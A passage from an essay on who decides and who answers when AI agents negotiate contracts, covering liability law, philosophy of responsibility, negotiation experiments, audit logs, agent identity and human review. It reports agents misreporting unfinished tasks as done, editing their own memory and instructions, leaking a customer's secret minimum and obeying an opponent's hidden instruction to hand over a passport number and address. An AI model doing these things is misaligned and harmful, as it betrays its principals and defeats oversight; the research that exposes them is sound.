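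But the Directive compensates individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from one of those kinds of damage, such as the loss from a bad bargain. The manufacturer therefore has no claim under the Directive against the software company or the developer. A consumer whose AI agent overpaid for a holiday would have no claim either. If a defect in the agent's software led it to buy an unsuitable heater, and the heater started a fire at the consumer's home, the Directive might apply.

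For most deals that AI agents negotiate, the buyer of the software must rely on national law or on its contract with the provider. The European Commission proposed rules that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

### Agreeing in advance who answers

The two firms could have avoided much of this uncertainty by making a short agreement before the negotiation. Under the Model Law, the parties' own procedure for attribution overrides the general rule in article 7, and their agreement also overrides article 8. They could have agreed, for instance, that any term outside a fixed list has no effect until a named person at each firm confirms it. Exclusivity would then have remained a proposal. Or they could have agreed that each firm accepts whatever its agent signs, which would have been worse for the purchasing manager but would have prevented a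 dispute.

Rules of this kind can also come from a marketplace that both firms have joined. Quoine's exchange had terms about completed orders, and Quoine lost largely because it had broken them. Software such as the Legal Context Protocol, which logs the terms that AI agents accept, could make it easier to prove what was agreed, but it wouldn't improve a bad agreement.

An agreement on responsibility binds only those who made it, so the two firms cannot decide between themselves that the developer will pay. It also cannot override mandatory law, and under the American Act, parties cannot agree to give up the right to correct a mistake made in dealing with an electronic agent. If the firms let their AI agents negotiate the agreement, they would have to rely on UNCITRAL's general rule, which attributes an output to whoever uses the system, to determine whether the agreement binds them. People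 should therefore make this agreement themselves.

### Taking responsibility by choice

Philosophers have defended a moral counterpart to these agreements. Promising and consenting change what people owe one another. When a patient consents to an operation, the surgeon may do what would otherwise be an assault. Kiener (2022) asked whether taking responsibility for AI could work the same way, with a person becoming responsible by saying the right words in the right circumstances. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that nobody was already responsible.

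Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had earlier proposed that military commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under their command. This would close Sparrow's gap, because there would always be someone to punish. But people probably can't make themselves blameworthy just by announcing that they are. An innocent man who volunteers to go to prison for his brother's robbery may be admirable, but he didn't commit it, and a court that knew this would be wrong to convict him.

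Kiener rejected their proposal and defended a more modest one, that people can make themselves answerable. A volunteer takes on a duty to explain, to listen to those who were harmed and perhaps to apologise. Unlike guilt, a duty is something people can create by choice, as they do whenever they make a promise.

If the purchasing manager had volunteered to answer for her agent's deals, that would not have made her blameworthy for the contract's exclusivity, but it would have given her good reason to read the contract soon after her agent signed it.

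The philosopher David Enoch argues that people can have a duty to take responsibility for things at the edge of their agency, such as what their children or their country do, even though they are not responsible until they take it. What an AI agent signs in a manager's name seems at least as closely connected to her as her country's policies. If Enoch is right, it would be wrong for her to refuse responsibility for the clause, even if she could not have prevented it.

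Kiener later claims that many people are already answerable. If so, volunteering matters less, because a volunteer only agrees to answer first. But the earlier idea does not depend on this claim, because someone who believes responsibility gaps exist can still accept that people can fill them by volunteering.

Assigning responsibility to somebody else is fair only if that person has enough power and information to do something about the outcome and is reasonably free to decline. A director can announce that the most junior buyer will answer for everything the firm's AI agents sign. As her employer, he may be entitled to ask her for explanations. But if she cannot change the agents' instructions or see their contracts, he has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. Her agreement would mean little if she might lose her job for refusing.

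### Naming who pays and finding who decided

The obvious objection to this view is that we can know who must pay without knowing who decided. An insurer pays for a house that burns down, and an employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's careless turn, though neither decided on the harm. UNCITRAL separates liability from attribution, and attribution from anyone's state of mind. Its delegates considered a rule for determining what a party to an automated contract intended or knew, but left this to judges.

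Suppose that both firms in the example had first joined a marketplace whose operator promises to cover any loss from a term that neither side's instructions mentioned. The operator would have to pay for the lost savings, but the managers would have written the same prompts, and the agents could have exchanged the same messages. If somebody chose exclusivity in the original case, the same person or agent chose it here. An agreement about who pays doesn't change who chose the term, so it can't determine who did.

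Someone who holds this view might answer that some facts depend on rules. When a footballer accidentally knocks the ball into his own net, the other side has scored. The goal is real even though nobody on either team chose it. In the same way, "the manufacturer agreed to exclusivity" can be literally true because contract law makes it true. Lawyers who say that the manufacturer decided may mean no more than this.

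Law or agreement can settle liability and, in part, answerability, since people can create a duty to explain by accepting it. Neither can settle who chose what. The rules of football determine that an own goal counts, but a coach who wants to prevent another needs to know whether the defender slipped, misjudged the ball or took a bribe. Similarly, once the court has told the manufacturer's director that the clause binds his firm, he still has to find out whether the agent weighed exclusivity or ignored it, and whether anyone gave it a reason to concede.

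A clear legal rule can still make future deals more nearly the decisions of the people it holds responsible. When the purchasing manager first sent out her agent, she did not know that it might trade away her other suppliers, or that a court would hold the firm to the deal. If she sends it out again next year with the same prompt, she will know both. She will then have chosen to let it accept terms she didn't list, even though she won't have chosen the terms themselves.

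## How far people's instructions shape what their AI agents agree

The purchasing manager could test whether a different prompt would get her a different contract before she sends her agent out again. She could run the negotiation a few hundred times against a practice supplier, lower her price ceiling from $60 to $55, run it as many times again and compare the average prices. Then she could restore the ceiling and change the model instead. If the average price moves when she changes only one thing, that thing affects the price, and the size of the change roughly measures how much control it gives whoever sets it. She would need many runs because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a price of $52 in one run and $49 in the next.

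Researchers have now run several experiments of this kind. They disagree about how much instructions matter, partly because they tested different kinds of instruction.

### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the most realistic experiment, in which 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office spent a week in December 2025 trading their belongings through agents built on its Claude models. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into that agent's system prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents met in a Slack channel, where software gave them turns at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They bargained in ordinary language with no fixed protocol. Once trading began, no person intervened, and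 the agents made deals without checking with their owners.

Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same interviews. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees did not know this, and they learned which market was the real one only after answering a survey about all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then brought in their things and exchanged them.

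The models were assigned at random, so a consistent difference between Opus and Haiku is good evidence of the model's effect. Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each effect was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. These estimates cover only completed deals, and they may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding good trading partners.

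Prices for single items sometimes differed by much more. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. That gap is ten times the average effect, and Anthropic picked the bike as an illustration, so a good part of the $27 is probably luck. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 through Haiku, which opened at $40 and was talked down by a buyer. Opus opened at $60, and several buyers bid the price up to $65. The ruby's owner had given only one interview, so even the opening price, which looks like something an owner would decide, depended on the model.

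A better model moved the price by almost the same amount whether the buyer or the seller used it, which fits the view that the two sides decide a price together. Neither side could determine the price just by upgrading its own model.

### Tone and asking prices

Some employees wanted their agents to be kind to colleagues, but one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". To see whether such instructions worked, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

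Aggressive buyers did not pay less. They paid an estimated 56 cents more, a difference that could easily be chance. Aggressive sellers were not clearly more likely to sell. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. When Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could also easily be chance.

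The figures people gave their agents seem to have affected the deals, but the tone they asked for apparently did not. The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than the evidence about models, because nobody assigned asking prices or aggression at random. A seller who asked for $26 more, for example, may have had a better item. And with only 69 people, a modest benefit from aggression could have gone undetected.

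The agents did follow instructions about style. An employee called Rowan asked his agent to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it did, at length. In one exchange between two Opus agents, the seller's agent asked for about $75 for a folding bike. Rowan's agent, in character, offered $55, and they settled halfway, at $65. Rowan's instruction changed nearly all the wording of the negotiation, but there is no sign that it affected the price.

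Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel, tested instructions more directly. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would like. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model still affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. The re-runs answer the worry that aggressive owners in the first experiment just happened to differ from the others, though both experiments used Anthropic's own staff and models.

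Anthropic also measured how much the agents knew about the people they represented. Each employee ranked ten books, and so did their agent. The agents agreed with their owners about which of two books was better 61% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent with such a rough idea of its owner's taste will make many poor trades even if it does exactly as it was told. Anthropic blames the market's shortcomings mostly on this missing information and only a little on the trading itself.

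The exclusivity clause has a similar explanation. The purchasing manager's agent may have pursued her stated aim well, but it had no information about her second supplier.

### Being satisfied and being in control

The employees in Project Deal were mostly happy, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. On a scale where 1 meant unfair to one party and 7 unfair to the other, their ratings of individual deals were close to 4. Employees represented by Haiku got worse prices but were about as content as those represented by Opus. Deals by Haiku agents scored 4.06 for fairness, and deals by Opus agents scored 4.05.

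The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Twenty-eight coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A larger group might have shown a clear preference for Opus, but this one did not.

One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had judged his taste so accurately, but he would hardly have bought a second one himself. What he told Claude in the interview presumably helped lead to the purchase, but he had no chance to say that he already owned the same board, which would have prevented it.

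Satisfaction with a deal therefore doesn't show that a person controlled it. People are often delighted with presents they had no say in, and a buyer who haggles badly may be unhappy with a price she negotiated entirely herself. The manufacturer's director can't find out whether his staff control what their agents sign by surveying how pleased they are.

The results give some support to the view that no one decided, if that means no one was responsible. An owner whose agent ran on Haiku did not know which model she had, could not have changed it and did not notice its effect. She therefore meets neither the control nor the knowledge condition for responsibility for the few dollars she lost. But her ignorance was part of the experiment's design. A firm usually knows which model it is renting, and published evidence that the model affects the price has been available since April 2026.

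All of this comes from a small pilot. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to let AI trade for them with money Anthropic had given them, and the market was not especially competitive. Strangers with more at stake may bargain quite differently.

### Instructions about what delay costs

In supply-chain experiments, Liang and Xu found that something in the prompt affected who got the better deal far more than the model's capability did. This seems at first to contradict Anthropic's findings.

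A buyer agent and a seller agent negotiate a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells in shops for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The prompts also give each agent a discount factor, visible to both, that sets how much its profit shrinks with every extra round of talks. A dollar agreed one round later is worth 90 cents to an agent with a factor of 0.9, but only 40 cents to an agent with a factor of 0.4, which gives that agent a strong reason to settle quickly.

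The more patient side did better. When the buyer's patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers took 71% of the profit that the deal created. When the values were swapped, buyers took 40%. Game theory predicts about 91% and 13%, but all nine models stayed closer to an even split.

The choice of provider also mattered. With the same prompts on both sides, the buyer's average share was 40% when both agents ran on OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The buyer took 79% when Qwen's best model sold to Google's, and 61% when the two swapped roles.

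The invented supply contract had $20 a unit to divide, between the supplier's floor of $40 and the manufacturer's ceiling of $60. If the same shares held there, they would translate into these prices:

| What Liang and Xu varied | Buyer's share | Equivalent price in the invented contract |
|---|---|---|
| Patient seller, impatient buyer | 40% | $52 |
| Patient buyer, impatient seller | 71% | $46 |
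| OpenAI models on both sides | 40% | $52 |
| Google models on both sides | 50% | $50 |
| Qwen models on both sides | 70% | $46 |
| Google's best model selling to Qwen's | 61% | $48 |
| Qwen's best model selling to Google's | 79% | $44 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the two bargaining problems differ in several ways. But both managers had authorised all seven of its prices through the limits they set, and choices that neither manager had to think about would determine which price they got.

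Liang and Xu calculate that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how agents split the profit, and the model's capability for only 8%. But all the factors in the calculation together explain about 15% of the variation, so patience explains about 14% of the total. The calculation also leaves out the provider, which on the figures above could move the split about as far as patience did. Finally, the result depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The gap between 0.4 and 0.9 is very large, and patience would have looked much less important if they had compared 0.85 with 0.9.

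The contradiction with Anthropic's finding mostly disappears when we compare what the instructions were about. "Lowball at first" is advice on how to bargain, which a capable model may already do about as well as it can. A discount factor changes what counts as a good result, and the asking prices in Project Deal seem to have done so too. Other research also finds that principals matter. Liang and Xu report that Imas and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and found that deals still differed depending on who wrote the prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is somewhat in tension with that study. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) identified prompt strategy as a central influence in a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations.

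Patience is an unusual instruction because the patience a firm states in its agent's prompt need not match its real patience. A human buyer who has to restock by Friday can't help being impatient, but a firm with the same deadline can tell its agent that delay costs almost nothing, since a round of messages between agents takes seconds. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to choose the patience figure that gets the best results, which varies with the model and with whether it is buying or selling. However, the other side's agent also saw the figure in their experiment. A real supplier's agent would not see the buyer's prompt and could respond only to how the buyer's agent behaved.

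These findings support the view that people decided, but they suggest that several people shared the decision. The purchasing manager could have used patience to lower the price if she had known about its effect. Whoever picked the provider had comparable influence, and since the manufacturer rents its agent, that person was probably at the software company. The form of the messages also matters, because buyers using one OpenAI model raised their share from 42% to 51% when agents could exchange only numbers. A trading platform designer who removes the chat box may therefore shift money between buyers and sellers without knowing it.

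### Limits kept and secrets told

Some agents break their instructions. The loss-making deals that Liang and Xu's agents accepted against their instructions came mainly from two models that do not reason before answering. GPT-4o-mini reached a loss-making agreement in 36% of its negotiations, and a small Qwen model did so in 20%. In most of these cases, the buyer had overestimated its revenue. Such errors give little support to the view that the AI agents decided, because an agent that miscalculates departs from its instructions without choosing to.

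Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested agents' obedience under pressure. In the paper's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, an agent negotiates for a simulated customer against a scripted opponent in 252 everyday situations, such as a refund dispute, a medical bill or the sale of a bicycle. Each situation has seven versions, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The opponent cooperates in one version. In the others it makes very low offers, refuses to compromise, tries to get private information, invents a deadline, invents a rule, or hides an instruction to the agent in its message.

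The customer's instructions set two figures. The agent may accept anything above the higher figure without asking, must ask about anything between the two, and must never accept anything below the lower one. Some customers also forbid the agent to mention a particular fact, and in 30% of situations the customer raises the minimum partway through. Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the agent gets an acceptable deal where one exists, walks away where none does, and breaks none of its duties of loyalty, authority and confidentiality.

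The 17 models tested achieved this in 6% to 75% of episodes. A simple rule-based program managed 92%, so the task was possible. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach of duty. A test that checked only whether the agent closed a deal would have counted all of those as successes.

Agents mostly respected the minimum. All but two of the models agreed to less in 1% to 6% of episodes, and the two exceptions were among the smallest models. Agents were worse at keeping the minimum secret, and told the other side what it was in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. In one of these episodes, an internet company offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent, which used the model with the best overall score, asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the state if they could not agree on "at or above $145". The agent got her $145.

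Liu could measure the effect of such a sentence because the scripted opponent responds to a disclosed minimum by offering exactly that and refusing to go higher. The rule-based program normally captured 70% of the best gain available above the minimum, but it captured nothing when one sentence stating the minimum was added. Liu notes that this opponent is harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit what they learn. In Project Deal, for example, Rowan's cowboy agent announced in his first post that he had up to $100 for a bike, and the seller's agent still asked for only $75.

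Attempts to persuade agents with invented deadlines and rules hardly changed the results, but hidden instructions reduced faithful success by 12 percentage points on average and lowered it for every model. One agent read a message claiming that a compliance check required its customer's passport number and address, and supplied both. If the supplier's agent had won exclusivity with a trick like this, whoever at the supplier wrote the trick might have had the most control over the clause.

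Liu tested adding a checklist of duties to the prompt on only one model, where it made no clear difference. Code designed to block unauthorised commitments stopped nearly all of them, but it did not read the agent's messages, so it could not stop the agent from revealing the minimum.

Liu tested open-weight models of moderate size, with little or no reasoning before each reply. The best commercial models would probably do better, since the strongest models in the supply-chain study almost never accepted a loss-making deal. For the weaker models that many cheap services use, it is safer to conclude that people's instructions set the range within which a deal will probably fall. How the agent handles the conversation then strongly affects where in that range the deal lands.

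### Whether making a difference is deciding

Something can make the biggest difference to a price without deciding it. On List's account, an agent controls what it does only if its intentional state makes the difference, but prices also depend on things that are not intentional states. In Project Deal, a random draw gave one seller Opus and another Haiku. If the draw lowered the price of the bike, we would not say that the draw decided on $38. The researchers who arranged the draw did not decide on $38 either, because they had no particular bike or price in mind.

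The customer with the $145 credit is a more awkward case because her own instruction determined the amount to the dollar. If she had set her minimum at $143, the company would have offered $143, and if she had set it at $150, she would have got $150, provided the company could go that high. That is more control than the purchasing manager had over the $52. But she had wanted her agent to get as much as it could, and her minimum was supposed to stay secret. She chose the least she would accept, and that became the amount she got because her agent revealed it.

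A person can also decide something without affecting the outcome. Suppose the purchasing manager thinks carefully and writes, "Accept the first offer at or below $55." Unknown to her, the software company has put the same rule in the agent's system prompt, so deleting her line would change nothing. She still decided which offer to take, and whoever wrote the system prompt separately decided the same thing.

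Human professionals can be in a similar position when they work with an AI agent. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent that researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options and the agent had no influence, we would expect about 50%. Analysing data isn't bargaining, but the example shows that one party can make a decision while something else, here the random assignment, largely determines what that decision is.

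The difference-making test leaves out what people were trying to bring about. Two managers might rent the same model to negotiate for them and both end up paying $52. The first picked the model because it was the cheapest to rent. The second picked it to get better terms, having read that another provider's model tends to concede too much. The choice of model made an equal difference to both prices, but only the second manager chose it to affect the price. Even she did not decide on $52. She improved her odds of a good price, much as a defendant who hires a better lawyer improves his odds but does not decide the verdict.

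The test is more useful when we apply it to a narrower question. One employee in Project Deal, Mikaela, told her agent that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Without her instruction the agent would not have bought itself anything, but the instruction made no difference to whether it chose ping-pong balls or, say, a pencil. Similarly, in the supply contract, the managers' limits set the range of possible prices, while the models, their prompts and some luck determined where in that range the price fell.

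A court would ignore these distinctions and hold the seller of the bike to $38 as readily as to $65. But experiments like these could change what a firm can claim not to have expected, which matters under a rule like UNCITRAL's article 8. A manufacturer that rents a cheap model and says it did not expect a poor price will have to explain why it was unaware of the evidence that such models get poor prices.

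None of the experiments measured how often agents agree to a term that nobody mentioned. Liang and Xu's agents could settle only a quantity and a payment, and Liu's mostly argued over a single sum. Judging from the evidence on price, an explicit instruction would probably help a capable model and might not help a weak one. The manufacturer could test this by running its agent a few hundred times with the original prompt and a few hundred more with the added line, "Do not agree to any term I have not listed." If exclusivity disappears from the second set of contracts, the manager could have kept the clause out all along, though she did not know it. If it keeps appearing, she will need a different model, or software that checks the contract before anyone signs.

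## Whether records or human approval would show who decided

The manufacturer would have to know exactly what instructions its agent received and which model the agent ran on to rerun the negotiation. If nobody kept that information, the question of who decided on exclusivity may have a true answer that nobody can now find. Two possible remedies are to keep better records and to have a person approve every deal before it takes effect. Records can only reveal a decision that someone has already made, whereas an approval step is supposed to get someone to make one.

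### What a full record would contain

Suppose an arbitrator obtains everything that the two firms, the software company and the developer hold about the supply contract.

| What the record contains | What it could settle about the exclusivity clause |
|---|---|
| Both agents' instructions, including system prompts | Whether any person asked for exclusivity, forbade it, or told an agent to concede unlisted terms |
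| The messages between the agents | Which agent proposed the clause, which accepted it, and in what words |
| The model versions and settings | Which models bargained, and what a rerun would have to use |
| Tool calls (an agent's uses of other software, such as a database) | Whether the buyer's agent ever looked up the firm's other suppliers |
| Authorisations | Who let each agent sign, for which firm and within what limits |

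Such a record would settle most of the facts on which liability depends. It would also help with control, since the arbitrator could see who had the power to change the instructions or the model. The authorisations would identify a person for the manufacturer's director to question, which is a good start on answerability. As for choice, the record could rule people out. If no prompt mentions exclusivity or unlisted terms, probably no person chose the clause, though it is harder to tell from the record whether an agent did.

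Real records are usually worse than this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly with other agencies, describes several agents that approve payments together and make an error. Each agent does a small part of the work and the logs are fragmented, so it is hard to tell which part went wrong. Logs can also be too long and repetitive to be much use, and some tools operate outside the system the firm monitors.

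The guidance recommends a single log of everything that agents send one another. Within one firm, keeping such a log is mostly an engineering problem. But when the agents belong to different firms, neither firm wants the other to read its agent's instructions, which contain its price limit. A marketplace could perhaps keep both firms' records sealed and open them only in a dispute.

A firm can't safely rely on an agent's own account of what it did. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for faults in agents built on OpenClaw. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed that it hadn't. The agents could also edit their own memory files and operating instructions. A firm that wants reliable logs should therefore have separate software write them and keep them where the agent can't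 change them.

Even a very good record can leave people arguing about who was at fault. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that wrecked its owner's email set-up because somebody else had asked it to protect a secret. They published the full log of the agents' chat conversations but left open who was to blame. The fault might lie with the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of OpenClaw who gave the agent free use of the computer, or the company that trained the model. More logging wouldn't help much, because the disagreement is about what each of these parties ought to have done.

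They add that responsibility becomes more diffuse when one agent's action sets off another's. That fairly describes a chat server where agents and people all instruct one another. But two agents negotiated the supply contract in a handful of messages, so an arbitrator could trace in a few minutes who proposed and accepted each term.

### Agent identity and signed delegation

A log of messages is little use if nobody can be sure whose agent sent them. According to *Back to the Future*, a post by NIST, the US standards agency, people commonly give their passwords to their agents. If the purchasing manager had done this, the supplier's system would have recorded that she accepted $52 herself.

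Alternatively, each agent can have its own identity, with an identifier and a secret cryptographic key. The manufacturer signs a grant, much like AP2's open mandate, that lets this agent buy components for up to $60 a unit until the end of June. The agent signs its messages with its key, so the supplier's software can check that they came from that agent and that the manufacturer had authorised it.

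An agent may pass some of its work to another agent, such as one that arranges delivery, by signing a further grant, which should be no wider than its own. Anyone who has the whole chain of grants can trace it from the agent that acted back to the firm that started it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that firms record these chains and set an expiry time on each delegation.

Much of the technology already exists. NIST points to established standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give one program limited access to another without sharing a password. NIST also warns against long-lived keys that work for whoever holds them, because a thief can use one to pose as the agent.

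Signed delegation provides what security engineers call non-repudiation. The manufacturer couldn't later deny that its agent had signed, or that it had given the agent a $60 price ceiling. But, as with AP2's mandate, a grant that mentions only the price would not prove that anyone at the company wanted exclusivity.

In February 2026 NIST launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) to support industry standards, open protocols and research into agents' identity. Any guidelines it produces will be voluntary. In the same month Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked the public how firms could trace an agent's actions back to a human authorisation, and how agents could keep tamper-proof logs of their actions and intent.

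The announcement of a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), reported more than 600 formal responses and described NIST's project to demonstrate the technology as still only planned. NIST has also begun a series of posts on the subject, and the second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in late October. The work seems to be at the stage of consultation and advice, and a firm can't yet require its trading partners to meet a finished NIST standard.

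Booth and colleagues also limit the planned project at first to agents inside an organisation, and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. This excludes the case that matters most here, because the supplier's agent is external to the manufacturer, which has no particular reason to trust it.

### Why an agent accepted an offer

Suppose the buyer's agent ended the negotiation with the message, "Agreed: $52 a unit, with two years' exclusivity." The agent might have weighed the exclusivity clause and got its cost wrong, or it might have checked only the price against the ceiling. Its training might also have given it a habit of agreeing once the two sides are a few dollars apart. The message would be the same in all three cases, so even a signed copy wouldn't show which one had happened.

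If the software company kept the agent's private reasoning, the arbitrator could read that too. But this reasoning is more text from the same model, and it need not match the computation that led the model to accept. When researchers add a cue to a prompt to test this, models often follow the cue without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Capable models can also do considerable reasoning without writing any steps down.

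A private note such as "exclusivity costs us nothing" would be decent evidence that the agent considered the clause, though not proof that the thought made any difference. The lack of such a note would be weaker evidence that the agent ignored the clause.

People's reports of their own reasons have similar faults. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered. A human buyer who agreed to exclusivity might likewise sincerely tell her director that she had judged it harmless, when she had really agreed because she was tired and wanted to go home.

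We would still hold that she had decided. An unreliable account of why someone did something doesn't show that they didn't choose to do it, and it would be odd to apply a stricter rule to software. But the unreliability does affect how much the director can learn by asking.

With an AI agent, he can also use the causal test based on Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. If the firm saved the prompt, the messages and the model version, it could rerun just the last step of the talks with different costs for exclusivity. If the agent accepted in 90% of runs when the clause cost little and 10% when it cost a lot, it was clearly sensitive to the cost, whatever its notes contained.

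Nobody can do this with a tired employee. It is probably the best reason to keep full records, which are more useful for setting up an experiment than as testimony. But the experiment would show only how this agent tends to behave in that position, so the director would still have to infer what happened on the one occasion that counted. He couldn't run it at all if the provider had withdrawn the model.

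### What an approval proves

Suppose the contract could not take effect until the purchasing manager approved it. She reads the exclusivity clause, thinks about her second supplier, and approves. She has then decided, in the strict sense, that the manufacturer will accept exclusivity. Her approval gives the firm a decider it would otherwise have lacked, rather than uncovering an earlier decision by someone else. This is an excellent arrangement for a firm that signs one such contract a week.

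*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that the arrangement breaks down when there are too many deals. The paper is about programmers who approve code written by AI agents, but its argument is meant to cover any decision that is hard to reverse, including payments. On its definitions, a person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their formal right to make it. A person has capacity if, in the time available, they can understand the basis for the decision and how it might go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision takes effect and no one has both authority and capacity.

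A firm's reviewers can have both the authority to approve decisions and the capacity to understand them, as long as they don't have to approve more each day than they can properly understand. AI agents can raise the number of decisions that need approval almost without limit, because a firm can run many agents at once, but the firm can increase its capacity for review only by hiring more people. Once far more decisions need approval than the reviewers can understand, they still have the authority to approve them but can no longer know what they are approving.

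Suppose one reviewer has to approve 500 deals in an eight-hour day. She has

8 × 60 × 60 ÷ 500 = 57.6 seconds

for each, with no breaks. At 250 words a minute she could read 240 words. If a typical contract has 3,000 words, reading one takes 12 minutes, so H is 40 contracts a day and the firm would need 13 reviewers to read them all.

A reviewer in this position will look for short cuts, and Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated checks to help her makes matters worse. Each new check puts another green tick on her screen. Ticks are quicker to read than contracts, so she spends even less time reading the contracts. The supply contract might have earned ticks for its price, its delivery dates and the supplier's credit rating, but none for exclusivity, because nobody had thought to write that check.

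NIST describes the same danger as "consent fatigue". Attackers already exploit it by sending people repeated login requests until they approve one to make the requests stop. If an agent asks for permission too often, its user learns to click "allow" without thinking, and the approvals no longer provide the accountability they were meant to provide.

The argument is conceptual, with no measurements of how reviewers behave, and two of its steps are open to doubt. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that above a certain load, review stops working altogether instead of getting gradually worse. It seems more likely that a reviewer with five minutes per contract would catch fewer bad clauses than one with 12 minutes, but still catch some. They also define capacity as enough understanding to warrant responsibility, which comes close to assuming that a hurried reviewer isn't responsible.

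The manager who gave one person 500 contracts a day may still be responsible for that arrangement, even if nobody understood the particular contract. That manager had the authority to hire more reviewers or slow the agents down, and could have done the division above. Romanchuk and Bondar allow for this kind of responsibility. They think a firm has to choose between limiting the number of decisions, making someone responsible for whole batches or for the system, and letting the system act on its own while the organisation bears the consequences.

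The hurried reviewer decides that the contract should go ahead, but she doesn't decide on the exclusivity it contains. Similarly, someone who accepts a website's terms without opening them has decided to use the website, but we wouldn't say they decided on the arbitration clause in those terms.

### Blame for the nearest person

Romanchuk and Bondar also observe that an approval looks the same in the log whether or not the reviewer understood what she approved. When the manufacturer's director investigates, he will find her name beside the contract. If she approved it with a digital signature, she can't deny it. Good records and human approval can therefore give the director excellent evidence that she approved the contract without showing whether she had time to read it.

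The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this situation. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its builders. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. They made serious mistakes, but much of the public blame fell on them alone, even though the design of the automation had helped to put them in that position.

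Elish's point is about who gets the blame, and the nearest person may still deserve it. A reviewer who has 12 minutes for each contract and spends them on her phone deserves a reprimand. The director needs a way to tell her apart from a colleague who never had a real chance to review the contracts properly.

A firm can record more than the click, such as how long each contract was open on the reviewer's screen and how many contracts she sends back. It can also plant an occasional contract with an absurd term, much as airports test security staff with fake images of weapons. If the reviewer approves most of the planted contracts, her approvals are very weak evidence that anyone decided anything. If all her colleagues do the same under the same workload, the problem is probably the workload.

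### Limits set in advance and samples checked afterwards

Somebody can be answerable for 500 contracts without reading all of them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend a form of oversight in which a person sets limits before the agent starts work, inspects the results afterwards, and revises the limits based on what she finds. She writes what they call a "normative agenda", which states the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, what it should consider when no rule applies, and when it must stop and ask.

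The purchasing manager's agenda contained little more than a purpose and a price ceiling. A fuller agenda might also have included the firm's preference for two suppliers for every component, and a rule that the agent must refer any term outside an approved list to her.

In the paper's main example, an AI secretary handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal has a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader could have approved every refusal and still missed the pattern. She would notice it by looking at the whole week, and could then tell the agent to give students priority.

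Inspection can work in the same way for contracts, though random sampling is better at revealing an agent's habits than at catching a rare mistake. Suppose that 10 of each day's 500 contracts contain an exclusivity clause. A manager who reads 40 a day at random has a 57% chance of finding at least one of the 10 on a given day, and a chance of more than 98% over five working days. But if only one of the day's 500 contracts contains such a clause, her chance of finding it that day is 40 in 500, or 8%.

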